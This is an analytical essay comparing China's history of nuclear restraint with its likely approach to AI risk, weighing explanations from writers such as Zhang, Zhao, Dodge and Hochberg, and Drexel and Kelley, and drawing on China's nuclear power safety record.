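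She does expect AI to affect China's conventional and nuclear forces as well as the substitutes. If AI gave China a large battlefield advantage, China might try to win conventional wars decisively instead of relying on substitutes. Kania more readily treats AI as a source of pressure in its own right. She writes that AI and unmanned systems promise "new near-term pathways for coercive leverage", and that China is already using unmanned systems to pressure Taiwanese and American decision-makers.

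The two writers disagree less than this suggests. Cunningham asks whether AI is itself a weapon that can be used to threaten escalation. Even if it isn't, it can make cyberattacks or missiles more effective. For a forecast, why China's leaders chose the substitutes matters more than whether AI counts as one. They wanted something they could develop quickly and use short of nuclear war. Many military uses of AI fit that description, and hardly any of the reasons for not building a large nuclear arsenal apply to them. On this comparison, China's past nuclear restraint is a poor guide to how hard it will pursue AI.

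Cyber weapons are also a precedent for how China might control AI. Around 2010, according to Cunningham, Chinese leaders realised that their increasingly digital country was vulnerable to cyberattack and began to worry about blowback from the army's operations. They responded by tightening command of offensive cyber operations. She also found that the party's ability to control a weapon was an unstated factor in its choice of weapons. Cunningham does not turn this into a forecast about AI, but if China followed the same pattern, it would pursue the technology early and tighten control after the danger to China became clear. That might be adequate for AI accidents that give some warning, but it would be a bad way to handle loss of control if the first serious failure could not be reversed.

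### The claim that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the opportunist argument about AI directly. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They say Beijing strongly prefers international limits on AI because China is behind and would gain if others slowed down while it tried to speed up, and because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it.

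The evidence for the first reason is reasonably good. Dodge and Hochberg say China trails in foundation models, the large models on which many AI products are built, and in the hardware to run them. They cite a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite Chinese tender documents in which at least eleven organisations sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Buyers would have less reason to seek these chips if they could get equally good ones at home.

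The same cases are weaker evidence of cheating. They suggest that Chinese buyers evade American export controls, which China never agreed to follow. An AI-run espionage campaign that Dodge and Hochberg attribute to a Chinese state-sponsored group shows hostile conduct, but it broke no AI treaty. They base their claim that China breaks agreements on its behaviour in trade, and their example is one article about the American telecoms company Lucent. Their arms control cases are Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They give no case of China breaking an arms control agreement, so their claim that it "intends to cheat" is an assertion about motive.

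Zhao points out that Beijing has called for the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons for decades, yet took no part in negotiating the 2017 treaty that prohibits them and did not join it. The other nuclear-armed states were just as reluctant. This suggests that China supports some limits more in speeches than in practice, which fits opportunism, but it doesn't show that China would cheat on a treaty it had joined.

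Dodge and Hochberg have a better argument about opportunity. A secret violation is probably easier in a one-party state than in a country with independent courts, and inspectors would struggle to check what an AI model is for. They note that one model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design a protein on the same day, with no visible change to inspect. But their alternative, strict control of chips and other inputs, also requires governments to track the hardware. If governments can do that, inspectors could use some of the same information to check an agreement.

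They also claim that all states will undermine rules that stop them improving their relative position. That would include the United States, which makes China's motives much less distinctive. The remaining difference is that China's government could more easily hide a breach.

### Staying small after getting rich

The constraint explanation is weakest for the years after China had grown richer but before it built up its nuclear arsenal. Fravel and Medeiros say that money for modernisation became available after the early 1980s. Logan (2017), in *Hard Constraints on China’s Nuclear Forces*, gives estimates of 130 to 200 warheads in 2006 and 170 to 260 in 2017. The midpoints of those ranges imply growth of about 30 per cent in eleven years. The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China’s Nuclear Modernization Program* dates the end of China's classic post-Cold War posture, which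 included a small arsenal, to about 2019.

Those who see China's restraint as opportunism can say that wealth takes time to become military power. Zhao describes nuclear modernisation as gradual under Jiang and faster towards the end of Hu Jintao's time in office, before Xi removed most of the remaining barriers. That accounts for some of the delay, since new missiles take years to develop. But China overtook Japan as the world's second-largest economy in 2010, and poverty doesn't plausibly explain why it had only about 200 warheads in the years after that. If the leaders were waiting for a better moment, they were still choosing restraint when they could have afforded more weapons, though this doesn't prove that they would have chosen it indefinitely.

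### Why a weaker country might want limits

China may also want limits on AI without planning to break them. A country that is losing a race benefits if the race slows down, and can sincerely want an agreement for that reason. Dodge and Hochberg's first point therefore doesn't support their second. Self-interest may make the weaker country more reliable for a while, since it has more to lose if the agreement collapses.

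The design of a limit determines whether it favours the weaker side. Suppose the leading country can train AI models with 100 units of computing power and its rival with 40. An agreement that froze both at their current levels would preserve the leader's advantage. A common cap of 60 would force the leader to cut back and let the rival catch up without breaking any rule. An opportunistic country that was behind should support the cap and oppose the freeze, unless it expected to cheat.

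China has said it would accept some limits that look like freezes on its nuclear capabilities. A contributor to The Hill argues that the test ban treaty would prevent the explosions China would need to develop more efficient and varied warheads, and that a ban on producing fissile material for weapons would cap its arsenal. Both would leave China permanently behind the United States. China's stated willingness to accept them counts somewhat against the opportunist view, although China has given up little so far. It has signed the test ban, but Chinese participants in talks have said it will ratify only when the United States does. On fissile material, it has only expressed openness to negotiations.

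A country might also want limits on AI because it fears losing control of its own systems or being harmed by a rival's. If China overtook the United States, it would no longer have an interest in slowing the leader down, but a system that its operators couldn't stop would be no safer for China.

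## The case that restraint depends on the main adversary

In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Hui Zhang (2026), a Beijing-trained physicist at Harvard's Belfer Center, draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that since the 1960s China's leaders have sized their nuclear force against whichever country they considered the main threat. China still had only about 200 warheads after it became the world's second-largest economy, so poverty can't explain why the arsenal stayed that small. Zhang's explanation is that China had built it to deter the Soviet Union, and its leaders did not yet see the United States as their main enemy.

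On this account, China's restraint is real but conditional. China builds until it can reliably strike back, then stops, however many weapons the enemy has. How many weapons China needs depends on who the enemy is and how much of the Chinese force that enemy could destroy or intercept. Deng reasoned similarly in 1981 when he said that China would have more weapons if its rivals had more.

### A force built for Moscow

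Zhang starts from beliefs among Chinese leaders much like those Fravel and Medeiros describe. Mao told colleagues in 1954 that the bomb would "decide our fate", but he didn't think China needed many. In 1958 he told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Premier Zhou Enlai had said in 1957 that the force "should not be large" and that China was not racing the nuclear powers.

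If a few bombs on cities are enough to deter an enemy, the enemy's location matters more than the size of its arsenal, because location determines the range the missiles need. In 1965 the Central Special Committee, which oversaw the weapons programme, approved a plan for four types of missile in eight years. China faced both superpowers at the time, and Zhang lists the targets for each type.

| Missile | Soviet targets | American targets |
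|---|---|---|
| DF-2A | Soviet Far East | Bases in South Korea and Taiwan |
| DF-3 | Cities | Bases in Japan and the Philippines |
| DF-4 | Moscow | Bomber base on Guam |
| DF-5 | None listed | Continental United States |

After the border clashes of 1969, the Soviet Union became China's main threat, and Mao sought better relations with the United States. China began producing the DF-3 warhead without waiting for its proof test, and officers asked for tactical nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion. By contrast, according to Zhao, Deng's government underfunded the DF-5 missile.

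Zhang's account explains the DF-5 at least as well as the view that China was simply too weak to build more, because by then the United States was almost an ally and the missile had no other assigned target. Scarcity forced China to choose between missiles, and the Soviet threat helps explain which ones it chose.

### Why production stopped in the 1980s

According to Zhang, China's leaders judged their nuclear force sufficient in the 1980s, once it could strike back at Soviet cities. China then stopped expanding it and stopped producing fissile material, although it still had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States.

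Zhang's own earlier research suggests a more complicated history. *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (2017) reconstructs the shutdown plant by plant. The uranium plant at Lanzhou probably stopped making weapons material in 1980. The plutonium reactor at Guangyuan probably closed in 1984 and the one at Jiuquan by November 1986, and the Heping plant stopped producing weapons uranium in 1987. China has never officially announced the halt. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Modernizing from Behind* (2018) agrees on uranium but says only that plutonium production had ended by 1991.

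In the 2017 study, Zhang traces the halt to Deng's judgement that there would be no large world war within twenty years. This judgement replaced Mao's policy of preparing for war, under which China had built nuclear plants in remote mountains to protect them from Soviet or American attack. Together with the economic reforms of December 1978, it led the nuclear industry to turn to civilian work. The government cut investment in nuclear construction after 1981. In 1982 it approved guidelines under which military needs still came first, but the goal was better weapons instead of more material. The Union of Concerned Scientists also links the halt to China's turn from national security to economic development.

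The two explanations are compatible, since a government that feels safe can spend its money elsewhere. But the Soviet Union was still China's main adversary when the cuts began. Deng's estimate of the risk of war had changed, and so had his plans for the economy. The evidence from the 1980s therefore supports a looser rule than Zhang's, in which China builds less when its leaders feel secure, whether or not its nuclear force has reached a particular standard.

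### The change of adversary after 2011

Zhang says Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011, and Xi's military reforms of 2015–16 set the scale of the new force. A force built to hit Soviet cities was little use against an enemy across the Pacific. American counterforce weapons might destroy most of the Chinese missiles that could reach the United States, and missile defences might stop the rest. Zhang sees the build-up, which has more than doubled the arsenal since 2019, as China applying its old standard to a more dangerous enemy.

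The twenty years between the Soviet collapse and 2011 are harder to fit into this account. After the Taiwan and Belgrade crises of the 1990s, China was clearly planning for a conflict with the United States, but it turned to the substitutes that Cunningham describes and barely expanded its nuclear arsenal.

Zhang's defenders can answer that a country may prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without expecting a general struggle with the United States. They also have some evidence for when China's main adversary changed, since when Xi took power in 2012, Beijing was worried about President Obama's "rebalance" of American attention and forces to Asia. Without such evidence, the argument would be circular, because the build-up would be the only sign of the change.

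### Zhao's political explanation

Tong Zhao once gave an account close to Zhang's. In a 2021 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, he wrote that China had avoided a massive build-up because its leaders had other priorities and saw no immediate external threat. He still thinks the build-up is aimed at the United States, but in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) he argues that American weapons are unlikely to be the main cause.

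His first reason is timing. American forces improved gradually and fairly openly, whereas China's expansion was sudden. China had not expanded its arsenal much after bigger shocks, such as President Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield or America's 2002 withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. He is also puzzled that China has built hundreds of missile silos, when manoeuvrable missiles or better decoys would be a cheaper way to beat missile defences. Russia, which has the same worry, developed new delivery systems instead, though it already had a large arsenal and a treaty limited its size.

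Zhao also points out that senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were calling China's deterrent largely credible shortly before foreign researchers found the silos. When the news came out, Chinese state media said the silos were windmills. Zhao argues that if American weapons had forced China to build the silos, Beijing would have had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington.

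These arguments vary in strength. Zhang can explain 1983 and 2002, because in his account the United States was not yet the main adversary. But this concedes to Zhao that American weapons alone don't drive Chinese policy. The silos are a weaker objection. Zhao accepts that they help against a disarming first strike, since each one gives the attacker another target, and Zhang gives counterforce as much weight as missile defence. The experts' surprise is a stronger objection, although a secretive leadership could have had military fears it didn't share with them.

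Zhao argues that the arsenal is meant to change how the United States treats China. Earlier leaders also valued the bomb politically. Mao complained in 1964 that imperialist countries "look down upon us" for having only grenades, and Deng said in 1988 that without the bomb China would not count as a major power. Xi went further, telling the missile force in 2012 to become "powerful", a word his predecessors had rarely used for it. He made it a full military service at the end of 2015, told it in 2016 to speed up its development, and in 2021 ordered the armed forces to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrence.

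The missile force's new mission is "strategic counterbalance". Zhao takes this to mean that a large enough arsenal would persuade Washington that it can't stop China's rise and should treat China as an equal. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which a source close to Xi said that an inferior nuclear force could only bring more American pressure. Silos suit this purpose because China can build them quickly and American satellites can see them.

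Beijing's denials are also a problem for Zhao's theory, because a country that wants to impress its rival has a reason to publicize its build-up. He answers that China denied the build-up publicly to deflect pressure and gain time, while expecting American intelligence to notice it. That is plausible, but it means that either publicity or secrecy would fit his theory.

Zhao thinks Xi's policy has partly created the danger it was meant to counter. Xi expected American hostility, and his response included tighter control at home and a more assertive foreign policy. Western governments became alarmed, which seemed to prove him right. More recently, in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) argues that the nuclear relationship is shaped increasingly by widening gaps in perception and less by deliberate design.

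Events may also have encouraged Beijing to think that its arsenal deters Washington. Digi24's *Amenințarea nucleară a Chinei și „catastrofa” ce planează asupra relației cu SUA*, a Romanian report on a *Foreign Affairs* analysis, notes that Washington has become more careful about Taiwan since Donald Trump returned to office. Trade or other factors could also explain this caution.

### Where the two explanations part

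Zhang and Zhao agree that the United States is the adversary and that the decisions of 2015–16 were important. Neither describes China as on course to match the American arsenal. Zhang thinks China cannot reach parity, and Zhao finds no evidence in leaders' statements that they want parity.

Zhang and Zhao differ over what would satisfy China. Zhang argues that China needs enough surviving warheads to retaliate, a number planners can at least estimate. Zhao argues that China wants the United States to accept it as a peer, which no particular number of warheads would guarantee.

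Neither writer applies his argument to AI. The last three rows of this table extend their explanations to it.

| American action | If survivability drives China | If standing drives China |
|---|---|---|
| Limits missile defences but stays politically hostile | Build-up slows | Build-up continues |
| Improves relations but keeps adding counterforce weapons | Build-up continues | Build-up slows |
| Uses AI to track China's mobile missiles | Very strong reaction | Reaction depends on the wider relationship |
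| Releases a far better commercial AI model | Mild reaction, unless the model has a use against missiles | Strong effort to show that China can match it |
| Tightens controls on AI chips | Reaction mainly where military systems need the chips | Strong effort to show that the controls are futile |

Zhao comes closest to AI when he discusses trade. He says China has shown off its home-grown technology to convince Washington that export controls won't work, and he compares this with China's use of its nuclear arsenal to discourage containment. A government that thinks this way would want other countries to see its best AI systems. It would also struggle to accept an AI agreement that left China permanently in second place, even if it posed no danger to China's missiles.

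### How American AI could threaten China's missiles

If Zhang is right, the American AI systems that matter most to China are those that could help find its missiles, disable them or shoot them down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI might locate mobile launchers, make the ocean "transparent" so that submarines could no longer hide, or enable a missile defence that stops all the warheads an enemy has left. They distinguish these capabilities from weapons such as AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure, which could give one side a huge advantage but leave its rival able to retaliate.

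The earlier example of a country with 200 warheads, ten of which survive a first strike, shows why tracking would matter so much. If AI-assisted tracking cut the survival rate from one in twenty to one in forty, the country would need 400 warheads to keep ten. If AI also improved the enemy's interceptors so that they stopped half of the incoming warheads, it would need 800 for ten to get through. In general, the required arsenal is the number of warheads that must arrive, divided by the product of the share that survives and the share that gets through. As either share approaches zero, the required number grows without limit, and building more warheads stops being practical.

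It is uncertain whether AI could push either share that low. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubts that even an early superintelligence could do it. He points out that a country can protect its nuclear command systems from cyberattack by disconnecting them from outside networks. He also thinks that swarms of miniature drones, sent to jam missile launchers with small explosions, would probably miss some. Dozens of warheads might remain, which would be plenty by the standards of Mao, who thought four bombs enough for West Germany.

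However, China's reaction depends on what its leaders believe, and they could be wrong. They might fear a capability that doesn't exist, because they could not inspect the American system. They might also miss a real one, because, as Delaney notes, many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

### How a threatened China might respond

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an American race to superintelligence could provoke a war. They adopt the assumption of the race's supporters that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate to give that advantage over it, so China would have a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. China might prefer to steal the technology and keep up, but American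 security good enough to prevent theft would make an attack more tempting.

They see only three cases in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have little reason to race against it. The United States might hide its progress, which would be difficult given the electricity, buildings and supply chains involved. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning. Then the race would be close, and the United States would lose the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work.

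Katzke and Futerman say China's nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on its no-first-use pledge. The pledge would not cover most of the responses they discuss anyway, because China could carry them out with cyberattacks or conventional weapons.

Delaney's least severe options are cyberattacks on data centres and covert sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut cables. The others, in increasing severity, are assassinating researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear strikes. He thinks the severe options are much less likely. A conventional missile strike carries a special danger because China apparently has no long-range missile that the United States could recognise in flight as non-nuclear.

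He also estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply a 42 per cent chance of attacks that cause such a delay, and about a 25 per cent chance that the attacks happen and the United States backs down. They are one researcher's judgements, offered without data, but they show that he takes the possibility seriously without thinking it the most likely outcome.

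China's nuclear history suggests a more defensive response. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. From 1964 China began moving military plants inland, and its rules required new fissile-material sites to be "near mountains, scattered and concealed". In 1968 it decided to build a second plutonium complex quickly as a backup for the first. The AI equivalent would be hidden or duplicated data centres. This precedent is of little use in predicting whether China would turn to sabotage, because in the 1960s it had no realistic means of attacking American laboratories.

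The more worrying precedent is China's haste. It put the DF-3 warhead into production before its proof test because it feared the Soviet Union. Zhao adds that in 1964 Mao chose to test the first bomb as soon as it was ready, although waiting until China was closer to a usable weapon would have shortened the time the programme was exposed. Mao argued that the bomb's main purpose was to "scare people". If American pressure made China's leaders feel a similar urgency about AI, they might deploy systems before engineers had tested them properly. The same pressure might lead China to adopt launch on warning to save missiles it could no longer hide, which would add the risk of launching on a false alarm.

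Fear of a rival can also lead to an agreement. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but doesn't want to hold back alone. In their illustration, a country gets 10 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint scores 10p on average and racing scores 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine.

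That low threshold depends on assuming that winning the race is worth very little, because the winner might lose control of its system or start a war. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, a country would have reason to hold back only if it thought the other side was more likely than not to do the same. A Chinese government that worried about loss of control would therefore need less trust to accept a limit than one that thought superintelligence would be safe for its owner.

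### What would count against the adversary explanation

The adversary explanation is easy to fit to any build-up after the fact. The United States improves some weapon almost every year, so whenever China expands its arsenal, one can blame an American programme. If China doesn't expand, one can say that its leaders felt safe or were worried about someone else. In the numerical example, a fall in the survival rate from one in twenty to one in sixty would justify an increase from 200 warheads to 600. No outsider knows China's estimate of that rate, or how many surviving warheads its leaders want.

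Zhang says the extent of China's nuclear build-up will depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons Washington builds. If the United States visibly limited both and China went on expanding at the same pace for years, he would be wrong. Some delay wouldn't contradict him, since factories and construction projects take time to stop.

Zhao writes that China has reportedly added lower-yield, shorter-range nuclear weapons for limited strikes on targets such as American bases in East Asia. A country that only wanted to retaliate after a first strike would have little need for such weapons, so if the reports are right, the weapons are evidence against survivability as the full explanation for the build-up. Zhao's own theory would be in doubt if Washington treated China as an equal for a long period and the build-up continued anyway.

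China's response to AI offers a way to tell the two explanations apart. If China responded more strongly to chip controls and American commercial models than to AI for tracking missiles, that would support Zhao's explanation. The comparison would be difficult because China would probably keep its military response secret, and the United States may pursue all three at once.

An American slowdown in AI would test the adversary explanation against opportunism. If China's conduct follows its main adversary's, China should slow down too, whereas an opportunistic China would try to overtake the United States. The test would work only if China could verify the slowdown, because otherwise a frightened government would keep going just as an opportunistic one would.

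## The case that the nuclear record says little about AI

Whatever the reason for China's small arsenal, a critic can argue that it doesn't help predict how China will handle AI, because AI differs from warheads in ways that would matter even to a cautious government.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, lists such differences in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He says the comparison with nuclear arms control has "some merit" but that AI needs more innovative approaches. He is writing about how to negotiate with China, so using his list to judge a forecast of Chinese behaviour takes it beyond its original purpose.

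A difference between nuclear weapons and AI also has to shift the forecast in some direction to be useful. A forecast based on the nuclear record will overestimate China's restraint if restraint means giving up more with AI than it did with warheads, and will underestimate how careful China will be if AI gives a government new reasons for care.

### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, theory or institutions for lessons about governing AI. It sorts them by the problem they address.

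| Problem | Nuclear material | One lesson drawn for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed American plan for international control | Rivals won't see a plan that locks in one country's lead as fair |
| International security and strategy | Arms races and deterrence | Closely matched competitors are especially dangerous |
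| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and arms control treaties | Inspectors may find chips easier to check than software |
| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power and liability for accidents | Developers should show that risks stay below a set threshold |

These works are about how governments should manage AI, which is different from predicting one country's conduct from its nuclear past. Hatz's four categories don't include that kind of prediction.

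Hatz argues that critics who list differences between AI and nuclear weapons overlook much of the comparison's value. The comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people identify policies that will fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Forecasting a government's behavior requires a closer resemblance between the technologies than these uses do, because it assumes that the government will treat AI as it treated nuclear weapons.

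### Why restraint would cost more

China saved money by building few nuclear warheads, which generate no income, but holding back on AI would mean giving up income and growth. China would therefore probably show less restraint on AI than its nuclear record suggests.

China's nuclear power industry shows how much commercial value can matter. The government kept its nuclear arsenal small but expanded nuclear technology when it produced electricity to sell. *Nuclear Safety in China* (State Council Information Office, 2019) reports that by June 2019 China had 47 power reactors in operation and 11 under construction, more than any other country was building. At that time it still had only about 200 warheads. *China's nuclear power capacity ranks 1st globally* (Zheng, 2026) reports 60 reactors in commercial operation and 112 operating or approved.

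Companies add to the pressure to expand AI. Sullivan says that competing private firms drive AI development, "at least in the US", and companies build China's leading models too. Fravel and Medeiros thought China's nuclear arsenal stayed small partly because the officers most likely to ask for more weapons had little say. AI companies have more opportunity than those officers did to press for expansion, and they profit from it. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China* reports that the State Council Research Office, which advises the government, warned in January 2011 about provincial and corporate enthusiasm for new nuclear plants, even though the state is much more dominant in nuclear power than in AI. The Communist Party can stop a company more easily than Washington can, which reduces this pressure, but officials first have to notice the danger.

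AI's civilian and military uses are also harder to separate than those of nuclear technology. Sullivan describes a fairly clear line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and says the IAEA has long experience of policing it. In the 1980s China could stop making fissile material for weapons and turn its nuclear industry to civilian work. It has no such choice with a general-purpose AI model, because the abilities that make the model useful in research may also make it dangerous. If China limited those abilities, it would lose some of the benefits.

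This overlap could also lead to more control. Ordinary people use chatbots, unlike warheads, so a government that fears unrest has reason to regulate what chatbots tell them. China's AI rules partly serve that purpose. This is a reason to expect control but not necessarily safety, because a model that avoids forbidden political topics could still be dangerous in other ways.

Deng thought that extra warheads stopped being useful past a certain point. Nobody has shown that the same is true of AI capability, and this could be the most important difference between the two cases. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". If China's leaders believe this too, their past contentment with a small nuclear arsenal is a very poor guide to how they would handle AI risk.

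China's leaders may not believe they are in a race to build the most advanced AI. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a podcast, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says it is hard to call the competition a race. According to the episode's summary, China concentrates on practical applications and widespread use, while the United States prioritises AGI and superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies promote the idea of a race with China. A government that mainly wants AI to relieve labour shortages can tolerate being somewhat behind the most advanced systems. It would still want better models, but would have less reason to take large risks to get them first.

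### Capability that is hard to count

Missiles and warheads have signatures that other countries can detect. Sullivan points out that counting algorithms, or working out everything a given algorithm can do, is much harder. To stay close behind the United States, China would need to know how far ahead American systems were. If its leaders couldn't tell, they might assume the gap was large and push AI development harder than they needed to, in which case the nuclear record would again overstate their restraint.

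Poor measurement would also make the forecast hard to check. Foreign researchers could see China's missile silos from space, but a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show what its models can do. Hatz cites Baker, who argues that if governments concentrated on things they can verify, such as chips, they could reduce the problem to a level they have handled in nuclear arms control.

Sullivan adds that experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance. Some expect a "normal" technology that takes decades to spread, and others expect superintelligence within a few years. Mao, by contrast, could judge the bomb by what it had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Either low or high expectations of AI could make leaders careless.

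### Harm without a decision to attack

China's no-first-use nuclear policy restrains a deliberate act, and its leaders can keep the promise by not ordering a first strike. Loss of control over an AI system, however, would be an accident that could happen even if everyone involved wanted to avoid it.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says its policy demonstrates "utmost prudence and restraint in the use of nuclear weapons". That kind of restraint depends on a few people during a crisis, while preventing an AI accident depends on many people doing ordinary work well. Engineers have to look for failures, managers have to delay a profitable release when a failure turns up, and officials have to listen to bad news. A leader who would never use nuclear weapons first could still govern a country whose companies released badly tested AI.

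The weapons programme does provide some evidence about accidents, but it is mixed. Storing warheads away from missiles made an accidental nuclear launch very unlikely, whatever China's reason for doing it. But China began producing the DF-3 warhead before its proof test. No serious accident with a Chinese warhead is publicly known, though the programme is secretive enough that one could have been kept secret.

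The nuclear record might understate China's caution about AI, because losing control of AI could hurt China first, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. The United States has the same reason. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe travelling to China as private researchers to discuss loss of control with people there. But a government that wants to avoid an accident may still be bad at preventing it.

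### Drexel and Kelley's prediction of disaster

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington institute, argued in May 2023 that China would handle catastrophic AI risk badly. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, they write that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China". They hardly discuss China's nuclear strategy and instead cite its history of rushed programmes, industrial accidents and epidemics.

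Drexel and Kelley begin with Chernobyl, the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War. It came from a flawed power reactor and its operators' mistakes rather than from the nuclear war people worried about, and the Soviet government then handled it badly. Drexel and Kelley expect something similar from AI in China. In their account, censorship produces "disaster amnesia," in which the public never learns enough about past accidents to demand reform, so businesses and officials remain careless. China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 makes this worse, because a challenger tends to accept more risk than the country it is trying to overtake. When something goes wrong, officials hide it to protect their careers, and a small failure grows into a large one.

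Critics of the nuclear comparison draw their best examples from epidemics. Chinese authorities covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. The government later spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up, but in the first weeks of Covid-19 it delayed again. By the time it acknowledged human-to-human transmission on 20 January 2020, seven million people had travelled out of Wuhan. In the 1990s, local officials suppressed reports that people were catching HIV by selling or receiving blood, and at least a million people contracted it. These cases support the claim that officials pass bad news upwards too slowly, and an early sign that an AI system was escaping control would be this kind of news.

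Other examples fit less well because they weren't technological accidents. The one-child policy did enormous harm, but leaders chose it deliberately and kept it for decades. The writer Dan Wang, speaking at the Hoover Institution, describes both it and zero-Covid as social engineering. The two policies are evidence that China's government can pursue a target too far, which would be worrying in a rushed AI programme. The Great Leap Forward was also a deliberate policy, though the concealment of early warnings turned a bad harvest into mass starvation.

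The case of He Jiankui, who produced the first gene-edited babies, is ambiguous. Drexel and Kelley say he at first received praise in China and that the government changed its position only after international outrage. But he had worked in secret, and he went to prison. Drexel and Kelley also suggest that Covid-19 may have come from a laboratory accident. Nobody has established that, so it can't count as an example.

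Drexel and Kelley say that reforms after the 2011 high-speed train collision near Wenzhou had limited effects on public safety. But China's high-speed lines had no other crash of that size in the twelve years before they wrote, even as the network grew enormously. A list of disasters doesn't show how often China's hazardous projects succeed, or whether other countries do better. The Fukushima disaster happened in a democracy, and Drexel and Kelley accept that AI disasters "could strike anywhere".

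Drexel and Kelley's evidence about public opinion can also be interpreted differently. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. They connect this optimism with censorship. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* connects Chinese confidence in technology with forty years of visible improvement, during which the economy grew roughly a hundredfold. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* disputes the word "enthusiasm" and describes a response that Chinese society has learned through repeated upheaval. If either account is right, the survey is weak evidence that people have forgotten past disasters.

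Part of the argument is also dated. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, which followed soon after the article, Drexel called Chinese writers on AI safety "somewhat peripheral". By 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the leaders of a Chinese AI safety association with apparent government support included a former vice foreign minister and an important adviser to the State Council. Such people are not peripheral, although their prominence doesn't prove that companies follow their advice. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) still takes the darker view, calling China's "deficient safety culture" likely the greatest risk vector despite the government's regulations.

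### What China's nuclear power stations show

The best counter-evidence comes from China's nuclear power industry, which Drexel and Kelley use as their opening warning. The State Council Information Office says China's power reactors had run for more than 300 reactor-years by June 2019 without an event at Level 2 or above on the international scale, which rates Chernobyl and Fukushima at 7. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, makes the slightly weaker claim that no event has been above Level 2. The state broadcaster CGTN put the total at more than 600 reactor-years in *China's nuclear power units maintain good safety performance* (2025).

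These are official and industry claims, but a large release of radiation would be hard to hide from neighbouring countries. The more serious limitation is that major accidents are rare even in badly run fleets. Suppose a careful country averages one every 4,000 reactor-years and a careless country one every 1,000. The chance of no major accident in 600 reactor-years would be about 86 per cent for the careful country and 55 per cent for the careless one. An observer who first thought China equally likely to be either should become only 61 per cent confident that it was careful. The rates are invented, but they illustrate why a clean record of this length is encouraging without being decisive.

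China's response to Fukushima is better evidence of how its government handles danger, because the government substantially delayed a profitable industry after an accident in another country. Five days after the accident in March 2011, the State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear power stations and ordered safety checks of every nuclear project. It didn't resume approvals until October 2012. Construction already under way continued, but the government delayed four approved reactors and adopted a 2020 target of 58 gigawatts, down from earlier projections of 70 to 80. It also asked the public to comment on its new safety plan.

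Drexel and Kelley's theory can partly account for this, since Chinese censors didn't need to protect Chinese officials by hiding a Japanese failure. If so, China might learn more from an AI accident in America than from one at home.

At China's invitation, a 24-member IAEA team spent twelve days reviewing the country's nuclear regulator (IAEA, 2025). Its leader, Mark Foy, formerly Britain's chief nuclear inspector, credited China with "promoting a healthy nuclear safety culture" and called the regulator strong and competent. The team also wanted clearer plans for protecting people in an emergency, a documented process for planning inspections and a comprehensive programme for overseeing safety culture.

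The State Council Research Office said in 2011 that the 1,000 staff at China's nuclear regulator would have to more than quadruple by 2020. In 2019 the Information Office still put the central staff at 1,000, although it counted nearly 10,000 nationwide and the two offices may not have counted the same posts.

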